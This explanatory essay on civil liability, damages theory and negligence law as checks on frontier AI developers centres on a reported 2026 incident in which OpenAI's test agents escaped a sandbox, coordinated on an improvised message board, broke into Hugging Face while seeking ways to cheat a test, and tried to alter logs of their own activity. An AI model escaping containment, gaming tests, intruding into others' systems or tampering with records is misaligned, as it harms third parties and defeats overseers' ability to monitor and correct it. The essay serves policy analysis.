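# Legal liability and restitution as a check on powerful organisations and AI developers

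## Why payment after the fact is proposed for organisations that are hard to supervise

Legal liability is the duty to answer in court for harm to someone else, usually by paying money. Restitution is the related duty to give back what one gained at another's expense. In both cases, the court decides after the event who owes money to whom, and how much, rather than telling an organisation beforehand how to run its plant or laboratory. Lawyers and economists have long treated the prospect of having to pay as a check on powerful organisations, since managers who expect to pay for an accident have a reason to prevent it. Corporate, securities, environmental and nuclear law all use some version of this idea. Since 2023, legal scholars and legislators have proposed it for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

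Payment after the fact is most appealing where outsiders cannot follow an organisation's decisions as it makes them. An incident in the summer of 2026 put a frontier AI developer in that position.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. The models ran as agents, meaning that each could operate a computer and work through a long task without a person approving the steps. The tests took place in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's August incident report, agents began getting out of the sandbox on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models,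 datasets and code.

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, which the agents carried out while looking for ways to cheat on a test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the 30 September testimony of Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models in cooperation with their developers. Painter told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used a message board that the agents had improvised, he said, and about 700 took part in the attack.

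Hugging Face was the direct victim. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset service, reached credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models available for download on its site. The harm was real but fairly small, considering that the intruders had administrator-level access to part of the company's systems.

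Outsiders could know very little at the time. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It had logged more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on the 20th and said so publicly on the 21st. For the five days after its announcement, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but could not name a defendant.

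Later inquiries depended on OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. But their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in his summary of the investigation. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether OpenAI had investigated itself properly. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine such an incident.

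The public count of incidents is in dispute as well. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its complaint, which no court has yet tested, puts the number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents at more than 80, of which the company had made 27 public, according to IBTimes UK. (Most of the 80 need not have been successful attacks on anyone.)

### Why inspecting each decision fails

In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reported that Painter told the senators that agents now act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. On the message board, for example, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about six days, or about eight a minute. These were only a by-product of the work that a supervisor would have had to check.

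Apart from the problem of speed, supervisors can misread what they see, as people at OpenAI did. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board during a hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not at that point understand what the traffic between agents meant.

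An outside inspector would have had less access to the system and less knowledge of it. The records may also be poor evidence. Agents tried to alter logs of their own activity, although Greenblatt and his colleagues saw no sign that the agents had changed the master copies of the transcripts. At the same Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was partly not English and that people could not fully follow.

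Monitoring may still help. OpenAI says that the automated guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, though the outside investigators had no remit to check this claim. The guardrails were not running in the test environment. If the claim is right, OpenAI had a suitable precaution but did not apply it where it was needed. That looks more like a lack of incentive than a lack of knowledge, and liability is supposed to provide that incentive.

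### Charging for the result

A safety regulator overseeing a chemical plant writes rules about valves and sends someone to inspect them. Under liability, the plant decides how to manage its valves and pays for the damage if there is a leak. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, summarised the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it." A court has to establish that harm occurred, what caused it and how much the plant owes, but it doesn't have to review thousands of the plant's decisions.

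Another reason for using civil payment is that most civil claims for harm do not require proof that someone intended the act. Many criminal statutes, including those on hacking, do require it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that autonomous systems make such proof difficult, according to Liu.

Those claims belong mainly to the law of tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money, as when a newspaper prints a damaging falsehood about a shopkeeper. The two kinds that matter most for accidents are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a supermarket leaves a spill on the floor for hours and a customer slips on it. Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness, so a demolition firm that uses explosives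 pays for the neighbour's cracked wall however careful it was. The injured person sues in both cases, but has to show what the organisation did wrong internally only under negligence. This makes a large difference when outsiders cannot see into the organisation.

What the defendant then owes can take several forms.

| What a court can order | Example | Who can ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages: money that makes good the claimant's loss | A driver who ran a red light pays a cyclist's hospital bills and lost wages. | The injured person or, after a death, the family or estate |
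| Punitive damages: money on top of compensation, to punish or deter | A carmaker that hid a deadly defect pays an injured driver several times his losses. | The same claimant, in the same lawsuit |
| Restitution: giving back a wrongful gain or, in criminal sentencing, repaying victims' losses | An embezzler repays the employer as part of the sentence. | In a civil case, the person at whose expense the defendant gained; in a criminal case, usually the prosecutor, on the victim's behalf |
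| Disgorgement: surrender of the profits of wrongdoing, whether or not victims lost the same amount | A trader who dealt on inside information gives up the whole profit. | Often an agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission; sometimes a private party, such as a company whose director took secret profits |
| Civil penalties: sums set by statute for each breach, which go to public funds | A factory pays a fixed amount for every day on which it exceeded its pollution permit. | Usually a public authority, such as a state attorney general |

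A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, with no payment at all.

The question of who can sue has mattered a good deal in the Hugging Face case, because the company with the clearest claim to compensation has not used it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI and instead asked it for $100 million worth of computing capacity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also called for "radical transparency", meaning the release of complete records of what the models did.

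Others sued OpenAI in its place. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It seeks no damages, but asks for an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The group argues in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. California sued in November, alleging breaches of its Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's safety or comfort. The state seeks an injunction, an order that OpenAI abate the nuisance, and civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Khaleej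 Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

So the incident has produced at least two lawsuits, and neither of them asks for compensation for the victim.

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* gives the standard account of when it is better to charge for harm than to regulate safety in advance. Shavell treated both as ways to get whoever creates a risk to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. He argued that which works better depends on four things.

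Liability has an advantage over regulation when a company knows more than its regulator about the risk. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to choose its precautions. A regulator that knows less will set rules that are too strict in some places and too lax in others.

A frontier developer knows far more about its systems than a regulator does. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a regulator who studied only products on the market would never have seen it. The developer's advantage is more in access than in understanding. OpenAI had the June alert but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and no developer yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Regulators could close some of the gap through independent evaluation throughout a model's development, which Hobbhahn recommended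 and which would give outsiders part of the information that only the company now has. The gap favours liability, though a government could narrow it by choosing to examine models itself.

The threat of having to pay damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Safety rules don't have this weakness, because they apply before the harm occurs.

A large developer could pay a claim like Delangue's $100 million, but no developer could pay for a disaster that killed very many people. This is the most serious weakness in the case for relying on liability alone. The limit on what developers can pay strongly favours regulation for catastrophes, though it favours neither approach for ordinary harms.

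Shavell describes three situations in which an injurer might escape suit. The harm may be spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. It may appear so late that the evidence is gone or the company no longer exists. Or nobody may be able to tell who caused it. A company that expects to escape suit for some of the harm it causes will take too little care, even if it pays in full whenever it loses in court.

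Frontier developers are likely to escape some lawsuits because victims cannot identify them or choose not to sue. Hugging Face had technical expertise and thousands of logged events, but it could not identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward. A hospital or a small-town water utility would have had less to go on. If California's figures are correct, most of OpenAI's losses of control were still not public when the state sued. A victim that does know whom to sue may prefer to make a deal. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects the harms of AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace than those of climate change, where nobody can connect a particular flood with a particular source of emissions. That is probably true, but AI harms could be easier to trace than climate harms and still be hard to trace.

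Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation where accidents are rare. Regulation costs money all the time, even when the organisations it covers are careful, while the liability system spends money mostly after someone has been harmed.

For frontier AI, liability has only a slight advantage over inspection in administrative costs. There are so few frontier developers that inspecting them all would not take a large agency, whereas a trial over the conduct of several hundred agents would be slow and require many expert witnesses. Ohm expects "a lot of confusing case law" if Congress leaves the matter to existing doctrine. Strict liability would simplify trials because the court would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field with few settled practices. But because the risks include catastrophes, legal fees should probably not decide the choice between liability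 and inspection.

Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, while the risk that those responsible can't pay or will escape being sued favours regulation. He concluded that society should usually use both, in proportions that vary with the activity. Frontier AI fits this pattern closely, but the factors conflict more than usual because the company's advantage in knowledge and the worst harm it might be unable to pay for are both unusually large. People who agree on all four factors can therefore still disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first.

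### Centrepiece or supplement

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in the legal magazine *Lawfare* in 2024 that tort law has an important but secondary place in governing frontier AI. Weil, a law professor, took them to see it mostly as a stopgap until proper administrative regulation arrives. He replied in the same magazine that tort law should be the main instrument, with others filling its gaps.

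One argument for supplementing liability is that damages awards cannot deal adequately with very large harms. Another is that courts develop doctrine case by case over years, while the technology changes by the month. The three also doubt that the threat of a lawsuit will restrain a developer who irrationally underrates the danger, because a deterrent works only on someone who thinks the bad outcome might happen. They worry that strict liability would discourage innovation whose benefits go largely to the public. Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as political disinformation, have also never fitted well into a claim for damages.

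Weil starts from the premise that training and releasing a frontier model creates risks that mostly fall on people outside the company. The textbook remedy is to make the company pay for those risks. A tax can do this for carbon dioxide because economists can put a rough price on the harm from each ton, but nobody can price the risk of a training run in advance. Damages for harm that has already happened don't require such a forecast.

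Weil then turns the argument about knowledge against regulators. He points out that any safety rule rests on an estimate of the risk, whether or not its drafters write it down, and that they have to make this estimate early. A jury is better placed to judge because it makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way. This advantage is limited, since people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, and Weil does not address this. I think his best argument, and the hardest for his opponents to answer, is that rules can only require safety measures that somebody has already invented, whereas a developer that pays for all the harm it does has reason to look for new ones. This argument works only for strict liability, because under negligence reasonable care means following established practice, which gives a developer little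 reason to look further. Weil notes that his opponents concede this.

Weil accepts that existing tort law falls short on scale, and would have courts award punitive damages for near misses, events that did limited harm but could easily have become catastrophes. He concedes more on slowness and reckless optimism than his title suggests. He wants legislatures to write the liability rules in advance and to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious party has to agree before a release. He calls the insurance requirement "a bit of a hybrid". He also lists cases that liability would miss. Near misses might be too rare to produce many awards. A foreign developer might be beyond the courts' reach. One company's release might lead its rivals to rush, and no court would hold the first company responsible for what they did.

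The two positions are closer than they first appear, since both involve statutes and leave work for regulators. They still differ on whether the law should mainly require developers to follow a list of practices or make them pay for the harm they cause.

The Hugging Face break-in shows a problem with using damages to put a price on risk. It was almost exactly the kind of event Weil's scheme requires, a modest harm that a solvent company could pay for and that pointed to a much larger danger. But punitive damages need a claimant, and the victim wanted computing capacity instead. The state can sue without a willing victim, but the penalties California seeks, $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, are unrelated to the size of the risk. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. California may well persuade the court to count far more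 violations, but the injunction and the order to abate the nuisance are still likely to matter most to OpenAI. If a judge grants them, the court will be directing how the company runs its tests.

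## How expected damages change what a company does

A civil penalty of $200,000 would change little at a company of OpenAI's size. A $1 billion bill might change a lot, but only if the company thought it might have to pay and could do something to avoid it. In the economic theory of deterrence, a company compares the expected bill with the cost of preventing the harm.

### The Hand formula

The best-known version of this comparison comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York Harbor adjusted the lines that held the barge *Anna C* to its pier. The lines soon gave way, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. It sank with its cargo of flour.

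In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the court had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge had also been careless, and so should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand defined carelessness using three quantities: the probability P that a barge breaks loose, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which B < PL. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner bore a third of the loss. He left open whether it needed anyone there at night, since the custom of the harbour might settle that.

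Economists usually take P to mean the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose a company can spend $4 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $20 million to $10 million, so the precaution saves $10 million and is well worth buying. A company that compared the cost with the whole $20 million could spend $15 million to save $10 million.

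### Care and the amount of activity

Shavell (2005) gives the general argument in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be what a company spends on care, P(x) the chance of an accident at that spending, and L the loss an accident causes. The expected total cost to society is x + P(x)L, and the best level of care, x*, minimises this sum.

Under strict liability, the company bears both the cost of care, x, and the expected harm, P(x)L, so the level of care that minimises the total cost to society, x*, also minimises the company's cost. Under negligence, it pays for an accident only if it spent less on care than the court's standard. Suppose that standard is x*. A company that meets it spends x* and owes no damages, so spending more would gain it nothing. If it spends less, its expected cost is x + P(x)L, which is at least x* + P(x*)L and so more than x* alone. The company therefore chooses x* under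 negligence too.

With the figures from the example, and assuming that the company always pays when it is liable:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | $20m | $4m + $10m = $14m |
| Cost to the company under strict liability | $20m | $14m |
| Cost to the company under negligence | $20m | $4m |

Both rules lead the company to take the precaution, but the company bears the remaining $10 million of expected harm under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence.

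The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much of an activity people do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of drivers, who sometimes hit pedestrians even when they drive carefully. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for those accidents and so has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive on a whim. If the drivers run taxis, their fares leave out the cost of the accidents, so people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover that cost and demand falls.

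Suppose the $4 million precaution belongs to a single product release, which would earn the company $6 million before any spending on safety. Under negligence, the company takes the precaution, releases the product and keeps $2 million. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $8 million, so it cancels the release. If nobody else gains from the release, cancelling is right, because the release costs society $14 million and earns only $6 million. In Shavell's notation, a company under negligence keeps adding releases until the last one earns only x*, but it should stop when the last one earns x* + P(x*)L.

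Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligence, but they would have to work out how many miles a person ought to drive, or how many models a developer ought to train, and they seldom try. Shavell extends the point to any conduct that a court can't easily observe or judge, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Nobody can build such details into a standard of reasonable care, but someone who pays for every accident still has a reason to attend to them. A frontier developer makes many such choices in a training run, so strict liability is more useful for AI development than for an industry with a few well-understood precautions.

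Under strict liability, victims who know they will be fully compensated have less reason to help prevent accidents. Courts can discourage carelessness by denying or reducing a careless victim's compensation, but careful victims still have no reason to cut back on their own risky activity. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives for both care and activity. Strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. This seems true when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, since the stranger can improve its security but can hardly stop using computers. It is less clearly true when the victim is a customer who chose to give the agent access.

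American courts nevertheless use negligence for most accidents. They generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that they should drop the second condition, because a dangerous activity is no less dangerous when many people take part in it.

### When only some injuries lead to payment

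So far in this example, the company has paid every time it was liable, but companies sometimes avoid being sued. If only one injury in four leads to payment, the precaution saves the company $2.5 million rather than $10 million. It still costs $4 million, so a company that looks only at its own expenses skips it. The company would buy the precaution only if its chance of having to pay were at least 40%.

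*Deterrence and Damages* describes the usual correction, the multiplier principle. If p is the chance that the injurer has to pay, the court should award the harm multiplied by 1/p. When p is one in four, the award is four times the harm, or $4 billion. The precaution then saves the company 1% × ¼ × $4 billion, which is $10 million again. An award of 1.6 times the harm would be just enough for a $4 million precaution to break even. The full multiple is necessary because the company may have other worthwhile precautions, some costing $8 million or $9 million.

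Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude in *Punitive Damages* that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, a company that spills oil in front of witnesses should pay only for the damage, even if its conduct was disgraceful, while a company that dumps the same oil at night, when it might not be caught, should pay several times that amount.

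The multiplier is hard to apply because, to estimate p, a court needs to know how many similar injuries never led to payment, and nobody has counted them. If the court thinks p is one in four when it is really one in two, the company expects to pay twice the harm it causes, and will spend up to $20 million on a precaution that prevents $10 million of harm. Larger damages also make hiding an accident more valuable. Cutting the chance of having to pay from 25% to 20% is worth $50 million to a company that faces a $1 billion award, and $200 million to one that faces $4 billion.

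A court could reduce this problem by dropping the multiplier for companies that report their own accidents. A company that reported an accident would owe $1 billion for certain, while one that hid it would face a one-in-four chance of owing $4 billion. The expected cost is the same, so on average a company would gain nothing by hiding. OpenAI came forward about Hugging Face, and a developer in its position should not have to pay more for doing so.

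Even a well-chosen damages multiplier adds no further deterrence once the award exceeds what the company can pay. American law also limits punitive damages in ways that have little to do with the probability that the company will be held liable.

### Evidence from medicine and driving

Nobody can count the accidents that the threat of damages prevented, so researchers compare places where a legal change reduced liability with places where the law stayed the same. If the threat of damages prevents accidents, injuries should rise where liability fell.

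Medical malpractice law provides many such changes. Juries can award injured patients noneconomic damages, meaning money for pain and suffering rather than for bills or lost wages, and many American states have capped these awards. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas did so between 2003 and 2005. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examines how patient safety in hospitals changed after caps like these. An earlier draft compared the five states with 26 others on 22 measures of patient safety. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) gives the draft's main estimates as a 31% fall in payouts per physician and a 16% rise in preventable injuries.

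That is the clearest evidence for deterrence, though it has limits. Nora Freeman Engstrom pointed out in a 2015 review for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, that the safety measures come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black acknowledged that something else may also have changed in the five states at about the same time. They found that hospitals made more mistakes after the caps but that the extra mistakes did not usually kill anyone. The decline in safety was gradual, so researchers who looked only at the first year or two might have missed it.

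Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. They found that caps on damages had almost no effect on avoidable hospital admissions, cancer screening, injuries to mothers during childbirth, or hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a large benefit from the threat of uncapped damages. At the most favourable end of the range, hospital death rates were only 2% lower without a cap. The two pairs of researchers agree about deaths, so they disagree mainly about less serious injuries.

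Frakes and Jena also studied a different kind of reform, in which states began judging doctors by national practice instead of local custom. The quality of care rose substantially towards the new standard where it was higher than the old one, and did not fall where it was lower. Frakes and Jena attribute the difference to how courts define medical negligence, which is mostly by what other doctors do. Doctors as a group therefore set their own standard, and a cap on damages does not change what they have to do to meet it. If courts come to judge frontier AI developers by what other frontier developers do, larger awards may add little to safety for the same reason.

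Reviews of the wider literature mostly report null results. Needleman describes a 2020 review in which Michelle Mello and colleagues examined 37 studies and found that most showed no statistically significant association between a higher risk of liability and better care. Needleman, who was arguing for raising or removing California's cap, objects that many of the studies were too small to detect an effect. He also says that in all but one of the studies of legal reform, the estimates pointed towards worse care when liability fell.

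Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, weighed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally do not harm patients. Ten of 13 findings from the better-designed studies of caps and of reform in general showed a lower risk of claims, lower premiums or less fear of lawsuits, and none showed an increase. The caps did reduce the pressure on doctors, so the lack of harm to patients can't easily be explained by the caps having no effect. The review is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and a hospital association partly funded it. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a null result may only mean that a study was too imprecise to detect an effect.

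Some of the evidence they collected runs against the simple theory. Doctors who treat active-duty service members on American military bases are immune from malpractice suits. Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that this immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and hospital spending, with no detectable effect on the health of mothers and babies. The threat of a lawsuit had evidently led doctors to provide extra care, some of which was of little use to patients. Limits on joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, were associated with better childbirth outcomes in six findings, no change in three and worse outcomes in none. Deterrence may still explain this, if careless doctors take more care once they can't leave a richer hospital to pay their share.

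Researchers have tried the same test on drivers. Under no-fault motor insurance, an injured person claims from an insurer without proving who caused the crash, and gives up some or all of the right to sue. Careless drivers therefore face less liability, so crashes should increase. According to Engstrom, some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted pure no-fault systems. Others, using data from American states and more sophisticated statistics, found no effect. Many of the American laws still allowed lawsuits over serious injuries, which makes them a weaker test.

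Doctors may be especially hard to deter with damages. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six claims with merit receives no payment. This means about 1.7% of these patients are paid, so damages would have to be multiplied by about 60 to make up for the injuries that go unpaid. Insurance covers most of what doctors owe, usually at a premium that does not depend on their own record. A company that paid large awards from its own funds would have a much stronger financial reason to prevent accidents than most doctors do. The medical evidence is therefore a poor guide to how large the effect on such a company would be, but it gives reason to doubt that raising damages will reliably make an industry safer.

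### Benefits, races and distant losses

A company that expects to pay in full for every accident may still make choices that are bad for everyone else, partly because it can't charge for all the good it does. Suppose the product release in the earlier example would also bring the public $12 million in benefits that the company can't collect, perhaps because other firms would copy the idea. The release would then leave society $4 million better off. Under strict liability, however, the company would still expect to lose $8 million, so it would cancel, which is the loss of innovation that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung fear.

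Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, thinks AI developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable systems and leave most of the risk to others. Where the public gets a benefit that developers aren't paid for, a government can pay for it directly. Relief from liability is a poor substitute for a subsidy because it is worth most to the companies whose products do the most harm.

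Safety research is the clearest case for a subsidy. Once a company publishes a way to make models safer, its rivals can use it for free. If the research costs $15 million and would save each of three developers $10 million in expected damages, no developer will pay for it alone, even though together they would save $30 million. Weil accepts that liability can't solve this problem and suggests prizes, other public subsidies and private philanthropy.

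Competition can also make a precaution cost a company more than it costs society. Suppose the $4 million precaution delays a release by a month, and the delay shifts $8 million of profit to a rival. The precaution now costs the company $12 million and avoids $10 million in expected damages, so the company skips it even though it would pay for any accident in full. The cost to society is still about $4 million, because the rival gains what the company loses. A developer can also make this competition worse without directly harming anyone, for example by publishing details of a model that help others catch up. As Weil concedes, the developer would not have to pay for harm its rivals then cause.

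Liability reduces the reward for winning a race, since every developer that rushes has to pay for its own accidents, but it leaves the $8 million in place. A safety rule that delayed every competitor by the same month would remove most of it, which is one of the better arguments for having regulation as well as liability. Both approaches are weaker if development moves to a country with looser rules. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments, though a government that wanted to attract developers would have little reason to sign one.

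Managers may also give too little weight to losses that are years away. Suppose the $1 billion accident, if it happened, would happen in ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $10 million saving is worth about $6.1 million today, and the precaution is still a good investment. At 20%, the saving is worth about $1.6 million, and the manager skips the precaution. A manager who expects to have left by then may ignore the saving entirely, unless the law also holds managers personally responsible.

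In the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Daniel Filan asked about leaders who do not believe in the danger. Weil conceded that liability alone would do little to make them more careful, and pointed to his insurance requirement. An insurer's business depends on not underestimating risks, and premiums would make a company pay now for a loss ten years away. Filan replied that insurers might not know what to avoid either. Weil agreed that this would make his scheme harder to run, but thought it was an even bigger problem for regulators, who have to know both how large the risk is and what a company should do about it.

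## What an injured person must prove against an AI developer today

The sums in a deterrence calculation matter only if a court would order the company to pay. In the United States, a person injured by an AI system must bring a kind of claim that courts already recognise. The rules come mostly from state judges and differ from state to state. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explained them for readers without legal training in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). The first large batch of lawsuits over chatbots has since reached the courts, but Ramakrishnan still concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

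*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that software has no general immunity. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from many lawsuits over what other people post on them.

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm of a kind for which courts award damages.

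A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone suffers a physical injury. Under the general American rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care, even towards strangers. A pedestrian can sue a driver she has never met, and someone injured by an AI system likewise doesn't need a contract with the company that trained it. Courts make exceptions for some ordinary business conduct. Car dealers, for instance, don't have to check that customers hold a driving licence.

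Some people in the industry want an exception for AI models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that only specific applications built for particular customers should create liability. On that view, the hospital software might lead to a lawsuit, but the general-purpose model underneath it would not. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, but accepts that courts may have to narrow the duty in many such cases, since a developer can't foresee or insure against everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

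To show a lack of reasonable care, the claimant points to something the developer should have done, such as another round of testing or a faster response to an alarm. Nobody has to explain the model's internal calculations. Ramakrishnan compares this with cases about human error, which courts decide without knowing what happened in anyone's brain. A judge or jury can examine how the developer tested the system, who monitored it and how they responded to earlier problems.

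Causation is harder to prove, because the injured person must show that the company's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a month of testing and its chatbot later gives a user dangerous medical advice. The user must show that the extra month would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the company would have found the fault and delayed the release. Weil thinks this will be very hard to prove because AI models are opaque, and counts that difficulty as a reason for strict liability.

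Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the proof of causation when the usual standard would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a military hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that the overdose was negligent because it raised the risk of this kind of harm, and that the harm's occurrence was then enough to support a finding that the overdose had caused it. Judges tend to be lenient about causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness, so this answers Weil where the developer was plainly careless but helps much less where carelessness is a close question.

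A developer may also argue that someone else's crime caused the harm. American courts sometimes reject this argument when the crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling anthrax owed the public a duty to guard against the anthrax being stolen and used criminally. A developer that stores a dangerous model carelessly is in a similar position if a thief copies it and uses it to kill people.

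The comparison is weaker for a model that gives ordinary help to the public. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet and empty it. He doubts that the developer should pay merely for having released the model. LawAI, a research institute, told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. Such misuse is difficult to address because much of what helps a criminal also helps everyone else.

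Many AI harms will involve no physical injury. Courts allow negligence claims for pure economic loss (lost money without injury to a person or damage to property) only in narrow circumstances. If a ship knocks down a bridge, its owner pays for the bridge, but usually not for the sales lost by shops on the other side. Courts also restrict claims for purely emotional harm.

With AI, this restriction can leave a victim with nobody to sue. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. A human seller who did this would have committed fraud, but the AI agent isn't a legal person and the developer never intended to deceive anyone. Because the customer lost only money, the developer also had no duty in negligence to prevent the loss, so the customer would probably lose in court. Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem. He proposes that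 courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

Hugging Face would have the same difficulty if it sued OpenAI, although the rest of its case looks strong. OpenAI's response to the warnings of June and early July is evidence of carelessness. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, attributes the break-in to OpenAI's choices about what to build and how to test it. OpenAI's claim that its public guardrails would have caught the attack would also help Hugging Face prove causation, as would the fact that no human criminal intervened between OpenAI's conduct and the harm.

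But most of what Hugging Face lost was probably money: staff time, investigators' fees and the cost of replacing credentials. The agents copied code without destroying the originals. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that tampering with its servers counted as damage to property, or that its losses fell within one of the exceptions. If the agents had shut down equipment at a hospital and a patient had died, the family would not have to prove either point.

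### Product liability

Companies that sell defective products can be liable for the injuries those products cause, sometimes without proof of carelessness. The claimant has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

The defects most relevant to AI are bad design and inadequate warnings. In many states, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer design the maker could reasonably have used. For a chatbot, the safer design might be one that ends a conversation about self-harm and directs the user to a crisis line. This risk-benefit test is close to negligence, although it applies to the product rather than the maker's conduct. Another test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

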